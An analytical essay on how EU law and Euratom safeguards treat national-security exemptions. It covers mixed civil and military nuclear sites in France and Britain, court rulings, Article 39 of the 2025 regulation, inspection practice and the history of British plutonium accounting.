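Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (formerly Article 223, then 296) is more specific. It lets a state withhold information if the state considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A state may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. These measures must not distort competition in products that are not specifically military, and the Council keeps a list of the arms covered,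 which dates from April 1958. If the Commission or another state suspects abuse, it can take the case directly to the Court, which hears it behind closed doors.

A state may use the exemption for defense contracts only if it meets the treaty's conditions as the Court interprets them, according to SIGMA, a joint OECD and EU initiative that advises governments on public administration. The phrase "it considers" seems to leave the decision to the state, and governments long read it that way. Koutrakos, in *The application of EC law to defence industries*, writes that people took these industries to be "entirely beyond the reach of EU law", and that later developments exposed the flaws in that view.

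*Commission v Austria* (C-187/16), decided in 2018, concerned Austria's practice of ordering passports, identity cards, driving licenses and similar documents from one company, a former state printing house, without inviting other bids. Austria argued that secrecy and secure supply required a single trusted printer. Nobody doubted that forged passports threaten security, and the Court accepted that Austria could define its own essential security interests. But it ruled against Austria because the government had not shown that protecting those interests required abandoning competitive bidding. Austria could have imposed security checks and confidentiality duties on every bidder, and it had not shown that this would be insufficient.

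The Court took a similar approach to Article 4(2) in October 2020, in *Privacy International* (C-623/17). Britain had ordered telecom companies to give its intelligence agencies bulk data on their customers' communications. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the orders concerned national security. The Court held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, and that EU law forbade such general and indiscriminate transfers.

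The judges ruled that EU privacy law applied because the state had imposed duties on private companies. When an agency intercepts communications itself and requires nothing of a company, national law governs instead.

On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made companies keep records of everyone's communications. It held that a government may order such general retention when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order may last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it with binding effect. France's highest administrative court applied the ruling in 2021. It found the threat serious enough to keep most of the French system, but told the government to reassess the threat regularly. A state can therefore keep much of what it wanted,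 but it has to justify the retention and renew that justification over time.

Soldiers' working hours follow this pattern too. In 2021, in a case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, the EU Court of Justice declined to exempt all military work from the EU's working-time rules. According to van der Jeught (2022), the rules do not apply during initial or operational training and actual operations, to work too specialized for staff to rotate, or in certain exceptional events. Ordinary guard duty is covered unless one of these exceptions applies.

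In the Euratom cases, nobody disputed that the reactors were military, so the Court never had to rule on mixed use. It ruled on mixed use in 1999, in a case about Bolzano airport in Italy, which served both civil and military flights. A directive on environmental assessment exempted projects that served national defense. The Court confined the exemption to projects that mainly serve defense, so an airport whose main use was commercial needed the assessment.

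### Total exclusion and reviewable exception

Jason gives a way to compare the two models, because Geelhoed proposed one of them and the judges chose the other.

| | Total exclusion | Reviewable exception |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Military uses under Euratom, after 2005 | Article 346 |
| What the state must show | That the activity is military | That an essential security interest is at stake and the measure is needed to protect it |
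| Duties that remain | None under the treaty | All those the state has not justified setting aside |
| Waste data from Jason | Britain may withhold it | Britain hands it over unless it can explain the harm |
| Waste data from a warhead plant | Britain may withhold it | Britain can probably withhold the revealing parts |

The models treat most real secrets the same way but differ on harmless information with a military label. A total exclusion protects both harmless and sensitive information, so governments do not have to explain in court why something is secret. This is an advantage because the explanation can itself reveal part of the secret. Drafters choose one model or mix them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, is closer to an exclusion because it leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes.

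Review can also be slow. *Tireless* had been gone from Gibraltar for almost five years when the Court ruled, so a win for the Commission would have come too late to help residents. Making an exception reviewable mostly affects later cases, because a government has to prepare its reasons before it refuses.

Even if defense is excluded entirely, a court could still rule on what the exclusion covers. If Britain had called a commercial power station a military installation, the Commission could have sued, and the judges would have had to decide whether that was true. But much of the evidence would be in reports that states don't have to file for military installations. Under Euratom, the Commission would have to prove that the plant was civil, probably without those reports, whereas under Article 346 the government has to give reasons for withholding them.

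## How were civil plants in France and Britain covered when the same sites served weapons programs?

Euratom's inspectors tracked civil nuclear material even at sites that also served weapons programs. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, could work for a power company one month and a weapons program the next, but the Commission still kept accounts for the power company's plutonium. It was hard to tell the civil plutonium from the military plutonium after both had gone through the same pipes.

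### Inspection by right and inspection by invitation

Euratom inspects civil nuclear material in France, as the treaty requires, and did the same in Britain from 1973 until the end of 2020. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* gives inspectors access to the places, records and people they need to apply safeguards. Government officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must ask the president of the Court of Justice to order it.

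The IAEA inspects in France and Britain only because both countries offered to allow it. Britain signed an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 6 September 1976, which took effect in August 1978 and was published by the IAEA as INFCIRC/263. According to *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, this was the first such offer by any nuclear-weapon state. Britain accepted safeguards like those in other countries, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only".

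France followed on 27 July 1978 with its own agreement, which took effect in September 1981 and is printed in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/290* (1981). According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)519* (1977), France had agreed to talks on condition that the text took account of its special situation as a military nuclear power. The IAEA would check the safeguards that Euratom already applied to certain materials.

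The British government told Parliament in 1983 that its safeguards agreement was never meant to assure other governments that civil material would stay out of defense programs (Hansard, 1983). The agreement lets Britain withdraw material for national security reasons.

In practice, Euratom carried out most of the safeguards work. Before Brexit, Britain gave the IAEA a list of its civil facilities, and Euratom passed on accounts and basic design information for all of them. The IAEA then picked a few to inspect, including, according to a UK government factsheet, parts of Sellafield that held separated plutonium and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst. In France, Commission inspections are "by far the most numerous", according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference work. It adds that French authorities accredit the IAEA's inspectors, and that an inspection by either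 the Commission or the IAEA is formally an inspection of France, even on a company's premises.

### La Hague and Sellafield

La Hague in Normandy and Sellafield in northwest England were the hardest sites to safeguard. They were the only places in the EU that reprocessed fuel from power reactors, according to *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010). Each year they processed many hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material and separated several tonnes that could be used in weapons.

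A 1 percent error on five tonnes of plutonium is 50 kilograms, or about six of the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantities. A 0.1 percent error is 5 kilograms.

In the early 1990s the Commission concluded that it had to take its own samples from the liquid flowing through the plants. Shipping radioactive samples to a central laboratory would have been slow and expensive, so the Commission put a laboratory on each site. Analysts from its Joint Research Centre staffed the laboratories for more than 40 weeks a year. They measured most samples with X-rays and gamma rays, and checked about a tenth of them with a slower, more exact method, isotope dilution mass spectrometry. Casteleyn and colleagues report that accuracy improved from about 1 percent to better than 0.1 percent.

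That figure is for the analysis of a sample, and the balance for a whole plant is less exact. Inspectors also need to know how much liquid is in each tank and how much plutonium has stuck to the equipment or gone into waste. Still, the laboratories gave the Commission numbers that did not come from the operator. The one at La Hague has analyzed about 15,000 samples in more than two decades, according to the Joint Research Centre.

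Euratom's inspections at Sellafield, a site with a military past, took between 1,400 and 1,750 person-days a year from 1994, according to a government answer in Hansard for 12 December 2001. That is enough to keep six to eight inspectors there every working day. The answer also states that the inspectors went to every part of the site that held civil material, because the treaty covers all such material.

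Reprocessing left both countries with large stocks of separated civil plutonium. Around 2023, Britain declared about 140 tonnes, nearly all of it at Sellafield, and France declared more than 90 tonnes. Britain's stock alone comes to about 17,500 significant quantities. A defense program that wanted a few hundred kilograms would need well under 1 percent of Britain's stock, so it matters whether the accounts would show a movement that small.

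### Britain's own inspectors

When Britain left Euratom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already oversaw nuclear safety in Britain, took over Euratom's safeguards work there. Britain had promised the EU a regime with the same effectiveness and coverage as Euratom's. It also needed a new agreement with the IAEA, because Euratom had been a party to the old one. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/263/Mod.1* (2021) records the old agreement's termination. The replacement, INFCIRC/951, took effect on 31 December 2020.

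Under the new agreement (UK government 2018), Britain accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its facilities or parts of them, with the same exclusion for national security. The IAEA must verify that no one withdraws this material from civil activities except as the agreement allows. The boundary between civil and defense therefore did not change.

ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024* records 26 on-site safeguards inspections that year. Its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records 20, and ONR sought improvements after two of them. Britain had 67 material balance areas in 2025, not counting more than 130 small holders such as universities, so ONR made fewer than one inspection for every three areas. One of the 2025 inspections took two days in December at a Sellafield plant that converts plutonium nitrate. A safety inspector worked alongside the safeguards inspectors there, according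 to ONR's *Sellafield* (2026).

These figures aren't directly comparable with Euratom's person-days, because one inspection may take one inspector a day or several inspectors a week. Sellafield also stopped reprocessing in 2022, so there is less moving material to measure. ONR does more of its checking on paper. In 2025 it assessed every accounting report and sent the IAEA more than a thousand of them, containing about 500,000 lines of data.

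The IAEA was on site more often than ONR, with 31 inspections in 2025, but it inspected only four facilities on two sites. Material can therefore leave IAEA safeguards when it moves to a facility that is not on the agency's list. Sellafield plans to repackage or treat its plutonium and put it in a newer store, with a retreatment plant due to start in 2028. Britain and the IAEA have agreed to add that store to the list so that the whole present quantity stays under IAEA safeguards.

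Leaving Euratom also exposed a problem with converting reports between formats. British operators report in a format set by British regulations, and ONR converts the figures into the IAEA's format. In 2024 the IAEA needed help understanding why the records at Capenhurst differed from the reports it had received. In its next report, ONR mentioned such differences at "UK sites" generally. ONR attributes them to the conversion. In autumn 2025 the UK government consulted on changes that include adopting the IAEA's design questionnaires.

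The biggest loss for mixed sites when Britain left Euratom was that a body outside the government could no longer ask a court whether a British plant was really civil. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces regulations against operators, but it has no comparable way to dispute the government's own decision that something belongs to defense.

### Article 39, step by step

In France, the rules for mixed sites are in Article 39 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation, which has applied since July of that year.

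Its first paragraph entirely excludes from the regulation any installation in France, or part of one, that has been assigned to defense, and any nuclear material that France itself has assigned to defense. France can therefore exclude a single workshop and leave the rest of the plant under the regulation.

Article 39 of the regulation releases material earlier than Article 84 of the treaty, which does so only when special processing begins. As Article 39 is worded, the Commission can apparently stop counting the 60 kilograms of reserved plutonium in the earlier example as soon as France assigns them to defense, even if the cans stay on the shelf. A regulation cannot override the treaty, so the Commission could in theory insist on counting the plutonium until special processing begins, though France could cite the Jason judgment in reply. The accounts would show the change in either case,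 because the operator must report that its civil stock has fallen by 60 kilograms.

The second paragraph covers material and plants "liable to be assigned" to defense. The phrase is undefined, but it clearly includes plutonium that France has not yet committed to civil or defense use. The Commission and France agree on how much of the regulation applies to this category and by what procedures. France can negotiate how inspectors work around a sensitive area, but the agreed procedures may not stop them from applying safeguards to civil material or enforcing Article 77.

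The third paragraph sets a minimum for mixed installations, whatever the first two provide:

- A plant may work only with potential defense material at some times and only with civil material at others. Its operator must describe the design to the Commission in advance, as at any new plant, and the Commission adopts particular safeguard provisions for it.
- A plant may handle civil and defense material at the same time, with areas that security rules could close to visitors. The same duties apply, with exceptions for national security.
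- All civil material in either kind of plant is subject to the ordinary rules on records, monthly reports and yearly physical counts.

The particular safeguard provisions matter most in daily work. They set the boundaries of each material balance area, the points where the operator measures the flow, how often it must take a physical inventory, and where inspectors may put seals and cameras. At a mixed plant, they can mark off the civil part.

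A plant that alternates between civil and defense campaigns gets no security exception for its design, presumably because inspectors can come while no defense material is there. The weak point is the changeover, when plutonium can stay in the pipes. If 3 kilograms of defense plutonium remain when a civil campaign begins, the civil books will show a surplus, and if civil plutonium remains when a defense campaign begins, they will show a loss. Only a careful clean-out and count between campaigns can prevent this.

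A plant that handles civil and military material at once has to describe its design without revealing military information. The European Commission's guide for operators, *Commission Recommendation of 15 December 2005* (2005), mentions keeping especially sensitive design information at the plant under an inspector's seal as one solution, so that no copy goes to the Commission. This is a form of managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let them answer their questions.

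French operators are also exempt from some duties that apply in other member states, such as submitting a general description of each nuclear site that covers even the buildings without nuclear material. Elsewhere, the IAEA uses these descriptions to look for undeclared activity, which is not its objective in France. Describing every building near a mixed plant would also mean describing the military ones.

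### What changed between 1976 and 2025

*Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) already had the same three-part structure as these rules, and the European Commission's 2005 regulation copied it almost word for word. Most of the differences date from 2025.

| | 1976 | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | France and Britain | France and Britain | France |
| Storage named among the activities of a plant that handles both at once | No | No | Yes |
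| Inspectors' powers over civil material restated in the paragraph on agreed procedures | No | No | Yes |
| Agreed procedures must cover decommissioning | No | No | Yes |
| Other records may replace shipping documents | No | No | Yes, case by case |
| Duty to declare design changes on the list for mixed plants | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule on shipping documents is a concession to France. These documents show where a batch came from and where it went, which at a mixed site could reveal the weapons program's customers and schedule. Inspectors may now have to accept some other record. Without a document that a third party also holds, they would find it harder to catch an altered record. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) explains this change and the one on decommissioning only by the "experience gained" in applying safeguards.

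The last row of the table may reflect an accident. In 2005 one article covered both the first description of a plant's design and later changes to it, and that article applied to mixed plants. The 2025 regulation moved the duty to declare changes into a new Article 5, which Article 39 doesn't list. The Commission can close the gap, because a plant's particular safeguard provisions must specify which changes the operator has to announce in advance, but the duty now depends on those provisions instead of applying automatically.

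An older change affected how inspectors could check that material was used as declared. Under the 1976 regulation, an operator reported the intended use of each batch it received from another plant and the use it had made of each batch it sent out. By 2005, according to the Commission's guide, operators declared use in the description of the plant instead. For a plant that makes only reactor fuel, this saved paperwork without weakening the check. At a mixed plant, a single statement of purpose covers many batches, so an inspector has less information to check each batch against.

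The guide explains little about how the system works in weapon states because it skips the chapter on them. It states that it omits articles that had not changed, which may be the whole reason. The agreed procedures would show much more about where France and the Commission draw the line.

### One line, two owners

Suppose a reprocessing line handles 1,000 kilograms of civil plutonium and 400 kilograms of defense plutonium in the same campaign, mixed in the same tanks. The operator can close the material balance to within 1 percent, the standard deviation the IAEA's glossary expects for plutonium at reprocessing plants. One percent of 1,400 kilograms is 14 kilograms, or 1.75 significant quantities.

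At the end of the campaign, the line has produced 14 kilograms less than went in. Nobody can tell whose plutonium is missing, because atoms of the two kinds are not labeled. The operator can book the gap in several ways:

| How the operator books the loss | Civil account (kg) | Defense account (kg) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the input | −10 | −4 | Each side bears its share |
| All to defense | 0 | −14 | The civil books balance perfectly |
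| All to civil | −14 | 0 | Defense keeps 4 kg that it would otherwise have lost |

Under the 2025 regulation, when an operator mixes material that carries a supplier country's conditions with other material, those conditions apply to the product, waste and losses in the same proportion. Article 39 does not extend that rule to mixtures of civil and defense material, so the split between them depends on the procedures agreed with France, unless the civil share carries a supplier's conditions.

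If the loss is real, the choice of method shifts at most a few kilograms. The greater danger is that the civil account shows a loss that never happened. Suppose that all 1,400 kilograms come out, but the operator sends 414 to the weapons side and 986 to the civil side. The civil account then looks exactly as it does in the table's last row. It is 14 kilograms short of 1,000, and the standard deviation for that amount is 10 kilograms, so the gap is 1.4 standard deviations and no cause for alarm. An inspector who could see the total output would know that nothing was missing, but the defense account is closed, so she can't add the two together.

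A purely civil plant with the same throughput would also have an uncertainty of 14 kilograms, so the military work did not create the measurement error. Processing civil and military material in separate campaigns would leave an uncertainty of 10 kilograms on the civil side alone, which still exceeds 8 kilograms. Secrecy adds a place in the same building where missing material could go and nobody is allowed to look.

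Better measurement would solve most of the problem. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms 95 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the inspector needs a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.17 percent of the throughput. Chemical analysis in Euratom's on-site laboratories is precise enough for that, though the material balance of a whole plant might not be. France could also disclose a single figure, the line's total output. That would reveal how much defense plutonium went through, which General Béthouart expected France's partners to estimate anyway.

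The government of a weapon state also has little reason to cheat in this way. If it wants 14 more kilograms for warheads, it can openly assign them to defense. Hidden transfers would make sense only if it wanted to conceal how much it was making, or if the country that supplied the uranium had been promised that the plutonium would be used peacefully. Mixed accounts are therefore weakest for material under such a promise, where Article 77(b) is supposed to give the most protection.

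### Calder Hall, Marcoule and Capenhurst

Calder Hall shows why it is hard to classify a plant by its equipment, since its four reactors could be run to make weapons plutonium or to favor electricity without any change to the building. Britain opened it in October 1956 on the Sellafield site, and it was the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid on an industrial scale. Its designers wanted plutonium for weapons, and the electricity was a by-product. The kind of plutonium such a reactor makes depends on how long the operators leave the fuel in. Removing the fuel early gives plutonium suited to weapons, while leaving it in longer yields more electricity from the same fuel but makes the plutonium less suited to weapons.

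Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and announced in 1995 that it had stopped making fissile material for explosives, so Euratom's rules and British production of weapons material overlapped for about two decades. Used fuel from Calder Hall went to the same reprocessing line at Sellafield as fuel from civil power stations of the same general type. This is a real case of the invented example, though how much it mattered would depend on the actual quantities and how operators divided the losses.

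Marcoule, in the south of France, began as a weapons site. Its first reactor started in 1956, before the Euratom Treaty was signed, and its reprocessing plant, UP1, supplied plutonium for France's first nuclear test in February 1960. UP1 later also reprocessed fuel from France's civil gas-cooled power reactors, and it closed in 1997. Other buildings at Marcoule have been civil from the start, including the Melox factory, which makes reactor fuel with plutonium from La Hague.

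The civil and military parts of a site like Marcoule are easy to separate when they are in different buildings, as Melox and the old weapons reactors are. UP1 is harder because it served both civil and military customers. The new wording on decommissioning should matter there, since people who take apart such a plant recover plutonium from pipes, filters and gloveboxes years after anyone last recorded whose it was. France can call this residue military, in which case inspectors never see it, or civil, which adds material to the accounts that was never in them.

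Capenhurst, near Chester, moved from defense to civil work. In the 1950s and early 1960s its gaseous diffusion plant enriched uranium for British bombs. Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German shareholders, now uses centrifuges there to enrich uranium for power stations, and the IAEA has chosen the centrifuge plant for inspection. The site is now among the most closely monitored in Britain. This depended on new equipment for the civil work and a clear date after which the old plant no longer served the weapons program, neither of which Calder Hall and UP1 had.

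### Tritium at Civaux

In the newest case, the French armed forces ministry announced in March 2024 that the power company EDF would help produce tritium for French nuclear weapons at Civaux, a power station with two large reactors in western France. Euratom does not count tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of a warhead. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so a country with nuclear weapons has to keep replacing it. France used to make it in two military reactors at Marcoule, which it shut down in 2009.

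EDF puts rods containing lithium in the reactor core, neutrons from the uranium fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium, and France's Atomic Energy Commission then extracts the gas. The reactors continue to produce electricity. The plan was to run the first tests from 2025 if the nuclear safety authority agreed.

Neither lithium nor tritium is nuclear material under the Euratom rules, which cover uranium, thorium and plutonium, so the rods enter and leave Civaux without being recorded in its accounts. The uranium fuel consists of countable assemblies, and the accounts for them would balance exactly, as at any other power station. Those accounts would show how many fuel assemblies Civaux used, but not that it had worked for the weapons program.

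This also makes it hard to say which part of Article 39 applies. The paragraph on plants that handle civil and defense material at the same time refers to nuclear materials, and the only nuclear material at Civaux is civil. France could instead argue that the reactors are "liable to be assigned" to defense, a phrase that also covers installations, and negotiate special procedures. Otherwise, EDF is under the ordinary rules and would have to tell the Commission of any significant change in the plant's purpose or layout as soon as it decided on the work, and at least 20 days before starting.

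Under either reading, the fuel must still be used as its holder declared. If EDF declares that Civaux makes electricity and irradiates lithium for the state, irradiating lithium conforms to the declaration. Article 77(a) does not prohibit it, for the same reason that it did not prohibit a declared warhead.

Promises to supplier countries are more of a constraint. Australia and Canada, for example, supply uranium on the condition that it is used peacefully. It is debatable whether a reactor breaks that condition when it uses the fuel's heat to make electricity and its neutrons to make tritium for a bomb, because none of the uranium goes into the weapon. The United States avoids the question by using uranium that carries no such condition at Watts Bar, a civil power station in Tennessee that has made tritium for American weapons since 2003.

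EDF could do the same without moving any fuel. The 2025 regulation lets an operator ask the Commission to transfer a supplier's condition from one quantity of uranium to an equivalent quantity elsewhere. If the Commission agreed, the condition on Civaux's fuel would pass to uranium in another French reactor, and both sets of accounts would still be correct.

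## Has the defense exclusion weakened Euratom's accounts?

The defense exclusion leaves out a small share of the separated plutonium in Britain and France and most of their highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium, which both countries have made for weapons, contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The latest estimates, for the start of 2025, come from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent arms-control experts. The table combines these estimates with the older figures IPFM uses for military uranium.

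| Stock | Military (tonnes) | Civil (tonnes) | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British plutonium | 3.2 | 116.8 | 3% |
| French plutonium | 6 ± 1 | 99.5 | 5–7% |
| British highly enriched uranium | 21.9 (in 2002) | 0.5 | 98% |
| French highly enriched uranium | 25 ± 6 | 3.8 | 83–89% |

The British military figures rest on official data, while the French ones are outside estimates. IPFM's *Countries* puts France's total output of weapon-grade plutonium at 7 ± 1 tonnes and subtracts about one tonne for nuclear tests. The one-tonne uncertainty equals 125 of the IAEA's 8-kilogram significant quantities. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so an uncertainty of 6 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium is more than 200 significant quantities.

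Neither country appears short of fissile material. At 8 kilograms per warhead, Britain's plutonium would be enough for 400 warheads, and its government has set a ceiling of 260. France's would be enough for about 750, compared with the fewer than 300 it had officially declared. The French government has said that it kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War, and that this stock is "fully sufficient" for the new warheads President Macron has announced (quoted in IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials*, 2026). Tritium decays and has to be replaced, which is why France turned to the Civaux power plant.

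Not all civil plutonium is under safeguards either. Governments declared about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, but only about 146 tonnes were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The rest is covered only by promises not to use it for military purposes. Euratom covers 99.25 tonnes of the French plutonium, about two-thirds of the safeguarded total. IPFM counts none of the British plutonium as safeguarded now that Britain has left Euratom, which seems too strict, since the IAEA has selected stores at Sellafield for inspection.

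### Withdrawals and transfers

Material has moved between civil and defense stocks in both directions, and Britain's transfers are the better documented. Article 14 of Britain's 1976 agreement with Euratom and the IAEA let the government withdraw material from safeguards if it gave advance notice. By July 1998 it had sent 591 notices, according to Hansard (1998).

That number is a poor guide to quantity. Ministers told Parliament that most notices covered either material that went to a defense site for processing and then came back, or material that stayed there, such as depleted uranium for shielding or small research samples. They would not describe the remainder. Hansard (1989) records that a minister admitted "some permanent withdrawals" but refused to give details. A year later, according to Hansard (1990), another minister explained that the IAEA and Euratom received the details in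 strict confidence. For about two decades, therefore, inspectors knew what had left the civil accounts but the public did not.

In the Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, the government promised to limit future withdrawals to small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives and to publish information on them. In July 2000 it placed a list of past withdrawals, by year, material and quantity, in the House of Commons Library (Hansard, 2000). The regulator now issues a statement each year.

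ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025* lists a total of 5 grams of uranium, less than a milligram of plutonium and 408 kilograms of depleted uranium. The depleted uranium was in shielding containers that defense sites borrowed while they replaced spent radioactive sources. *Withdrawals for 2022* lists one 43.85-gram batch of plutonium, about 1/180 of a significant quantity, and *Withdrawals for 2018* lists 1.6 grams of highly enriched uranium for radiation detectors. According to ONR, defense sites buy such specialist materials from civil suppliers because no plant outside safeguards holds them in the forms the sites need.

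Far more material moved into safeguards than out of them. In July and August 1998 Britain placed about 4.1 tonnes of defense plutonium at Sellafield under safeguards, along with some 9,000 tonnes of depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium at five sites, according to Hansard (2000). Another 0.3 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium was to follow from Aldermaston, which makes the plutonium parts for British warheads. Together the two batches made up 4.4 of the 7.6 tonnes of plutonium that the Ministry of Defence then held, or 58 percent. Both are now part of the civil figure in the table.

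*Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), the ministry's history of its plutonium, explains why the 4.1 tonnes had been outside safeguards. The weapons program had never needed this plutonium, which was reactor-grade, a by-product of running the dual-purpose reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross for electricity or, at Chapelcross, for tritium. The ministry withheld the amount because outsiders, who already knew roughly how much plutonium those reactors could produce, could have used it to estimate the weapon-grade output.

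This classification is hard to reconcile with Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty, since the plutonium was neither intended for defense nor specially processed. It was stored at Sellafield in much the same oxide form as the civil plutonium there. The Commission's 1976 regulation used a looser test, whether material was assigned to defense, and Britain's classification stood from its entry into Euratom in 1973 until 1998. More than half of Britain's defense plutonium was thus outside the accounts only because the government wanted to keep a production figure secret.

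### Promises to suppliers and owners

A government can reassign its own plutonium to military use, but it needs someone else's consent when the material carries a peaceful-use condition. Japan, which has renounced nuclear weapons, owns 21.7 tonnes of the plutonium stored in Britain and 14.1 tonnes of the plutonium stored in France. Britain and France can't lawfully treat Japan's plutonium as a reserve for warheads.

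One such condition applies to Urenco, which runs the centrifuge plant at Capenhurst and is obliged to produce only for civilian purposes. Britain stopped making its own highly enriched uranium in 1962, and the United States has been its only source since, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). American deliveries come under a 1958 defense agreement that explicitly allows use in weapons and, separately, in naval fuel. For decades, Britain relied on an ally for its military uranium despite having an enrichment plant at home. Britain has now asked Urenco to support a military enrichment program, so that support must fit within the company's obligation or the obligation must change.

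Conditions on use are less effective when a state can exchange civil material for military material. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium for defense. The largest consignment, 4.1 tonnes in 1964–69, included plutonium from civil power stations. In 1964 the United States promised not to use civil British plutonium in weapons, and it has since given assurances that it kept this promise. Even so, Britain obtained military uranium partly in exchange for civil plutonium. Britain was outside Euratom when it made that exchange, so the Commission's accounts did not fail. Euratom's check that material is used as declared would probably not have caught it anyway, because an operator who declares an export for civil use and delivers it has complied.

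### What Britain found in its own defense books

*Plutonium and Aldermaston* covers the years from 1952 to March 1999. The ministry's staff reconstructed every known delivery to the site and every known removal, then compared the result with the stock they could count.

| Entry | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Acquired by Aldermaston | 16.83 |
| Removed from Aldermaston | 13.61 |
| Stock implied by the records | 3.22 |
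| Stock actually held | 3.51 |
| Unexplained surplus | 0.29 |

The surplus is 1.7 percent of all the plutonium acquired, or 36 significant quantities. The ministry attributes it to poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s, and gaps in the records support that. The early transfer documents from Sellafield no longer exist, and the surviving records for 0.37 tonnes of deliveries do not include the sender's name.

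A surplus does not rule out a loss. If the records had missed 0.5 tonnes of deliveries and 0.21 tonnes had disappeared, the table would look the same. Removals are also uncertain, since they include waste and material used up in weapons tests. The count of 3.51 tonnes is much more reliable, because the ministry made it with modern methods. So Britain knows how much weapons plutonium it has, but it can't fully show where the rest went.

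In *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the same review, the government said it did not believe that any state with such a program could ever account "with absolute accuracy" for the material it had made. The United States and South Africa had found similar discrepancies in their own histories.

Errors in civil accounts are easier to trace because the accounts are closed every year. ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* reports that the physical count of plutonium at Sellafield exceeded the books by 1.121 kilograms. The defense surplus averages about 6 kilograms a year over 47 years, though the comparison favors the civil side because Sellafield no longer reprocesses fuel. Capenhurst is a more instructive example. The count of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium there fell 5.6 tonnes short of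 the books, though none of that material can be made into a bomb as it is. Investigators accounted for all of it and traced the apparent loss to the way one plant operated, which nobody can do for a shipment made in 1955.

Britain published a second historical account, for highly enriched uranium, in March 2006. Acronym Institute's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006) describes it as the next phase of the plutonium review. The audited stock was 21.86 tonnes on 31 March 2002, but the government did not give the average enrichment, so readers can't convert that weight into a number of possible weapons. The stock would contain about 20 tonnes of uranium-235 at 93 percent enrichment, a typical level for weapons, but less than 9 tonnes at 40 percent.

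France does not appear to have published anything similar. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* uses official data for American and British weapons material and independent estimates for the other states. A change of policy looks unlikely soon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observes in its 2026 yearbook that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

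### Civil plutonium in a weapons plant

The ministry's history also contains the strongest evidence that the exclusion damaged the civil accounts. Before 1973 the UK Atomic Energy Authority ran Aldermaston and several civil research sites, and it used Aldermaston's workshops to make experimental fuel for civil reactors. This work continued for some years after Britain joined Euratom. The plutonium was for civil use, but Euratom did not safeguard it while it was at Aldermaston because inspections there could have exposed weapons secrets.

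According to the ministry's yearly figures, Aldermaston sent about 490 kilograms of plutonium, or 61 significant quantities, from April 1973 to 1984 to Winfrith and Dounreay, the two civil sites that received most of this fuel. Nobody intended this plutonium for defense, so the treaty's wording gave no ground for leaving it out. Britain exempted it by site, though Article 84 exempts material only by purpose and stage.

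The ministry concluded that, as far as its study could determine, no plutonium had been diverted from civil work to weapons. It pointed out that Aldermaston had sent 3,053 kilograms to civil sites and received only 667 kilograms from them. But this comparison leaves out Sellafield, which supplied most of Aldermaston's plutonium, including some for the civil fuel work. If Sellafield had delivered 3,000 kilograms of civil plutonium for that work, Aldermaston would have received 3,667 kilograms and returned 3,053, leaving 614 kilograms to explain. The net outflow makes a large diversion less likely but does not rule one out.

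The ministry also could not have settled the matter by following the material further back, because Sellafield reprocessed civil and military fuel in the same plant. It credited plutonium to each customer according to how much of that customer's fuel went through in a year. The ministry compares this to a bank, which balances each customer's account without tracing individual notes. The comparison is fair for quantity but less fair for quality, because two customers with the same balance may hold material of different military value. According to IPFM, the first used fuel from five nominally civil reactors also went toward the military stockpile.

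France's civil and military programs also overlapped. IPFM estimates that Phénix, an experimental power reactor at Marcoule, made about 340 kilograms of plutonium for weapons, and notes that France used its gas-cooled power reactors for the same purpose. Without a French historical account, nobody outside the government can check whether civil material went uncounted in France as it did at Aldermaston.

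### What the accounts can prove

A skeptic can argue that a weapon state's civil accounts are weak evidence about its weapons, because the state may move civil material into defense whenever it likes. The British government accepted that premise in its 1983 statement to Parliament. On the skeptic's view, inspectors spend thousands of working days confirming that plutonium is in a civil store, and their finding holds only until the owner moves it to defense.

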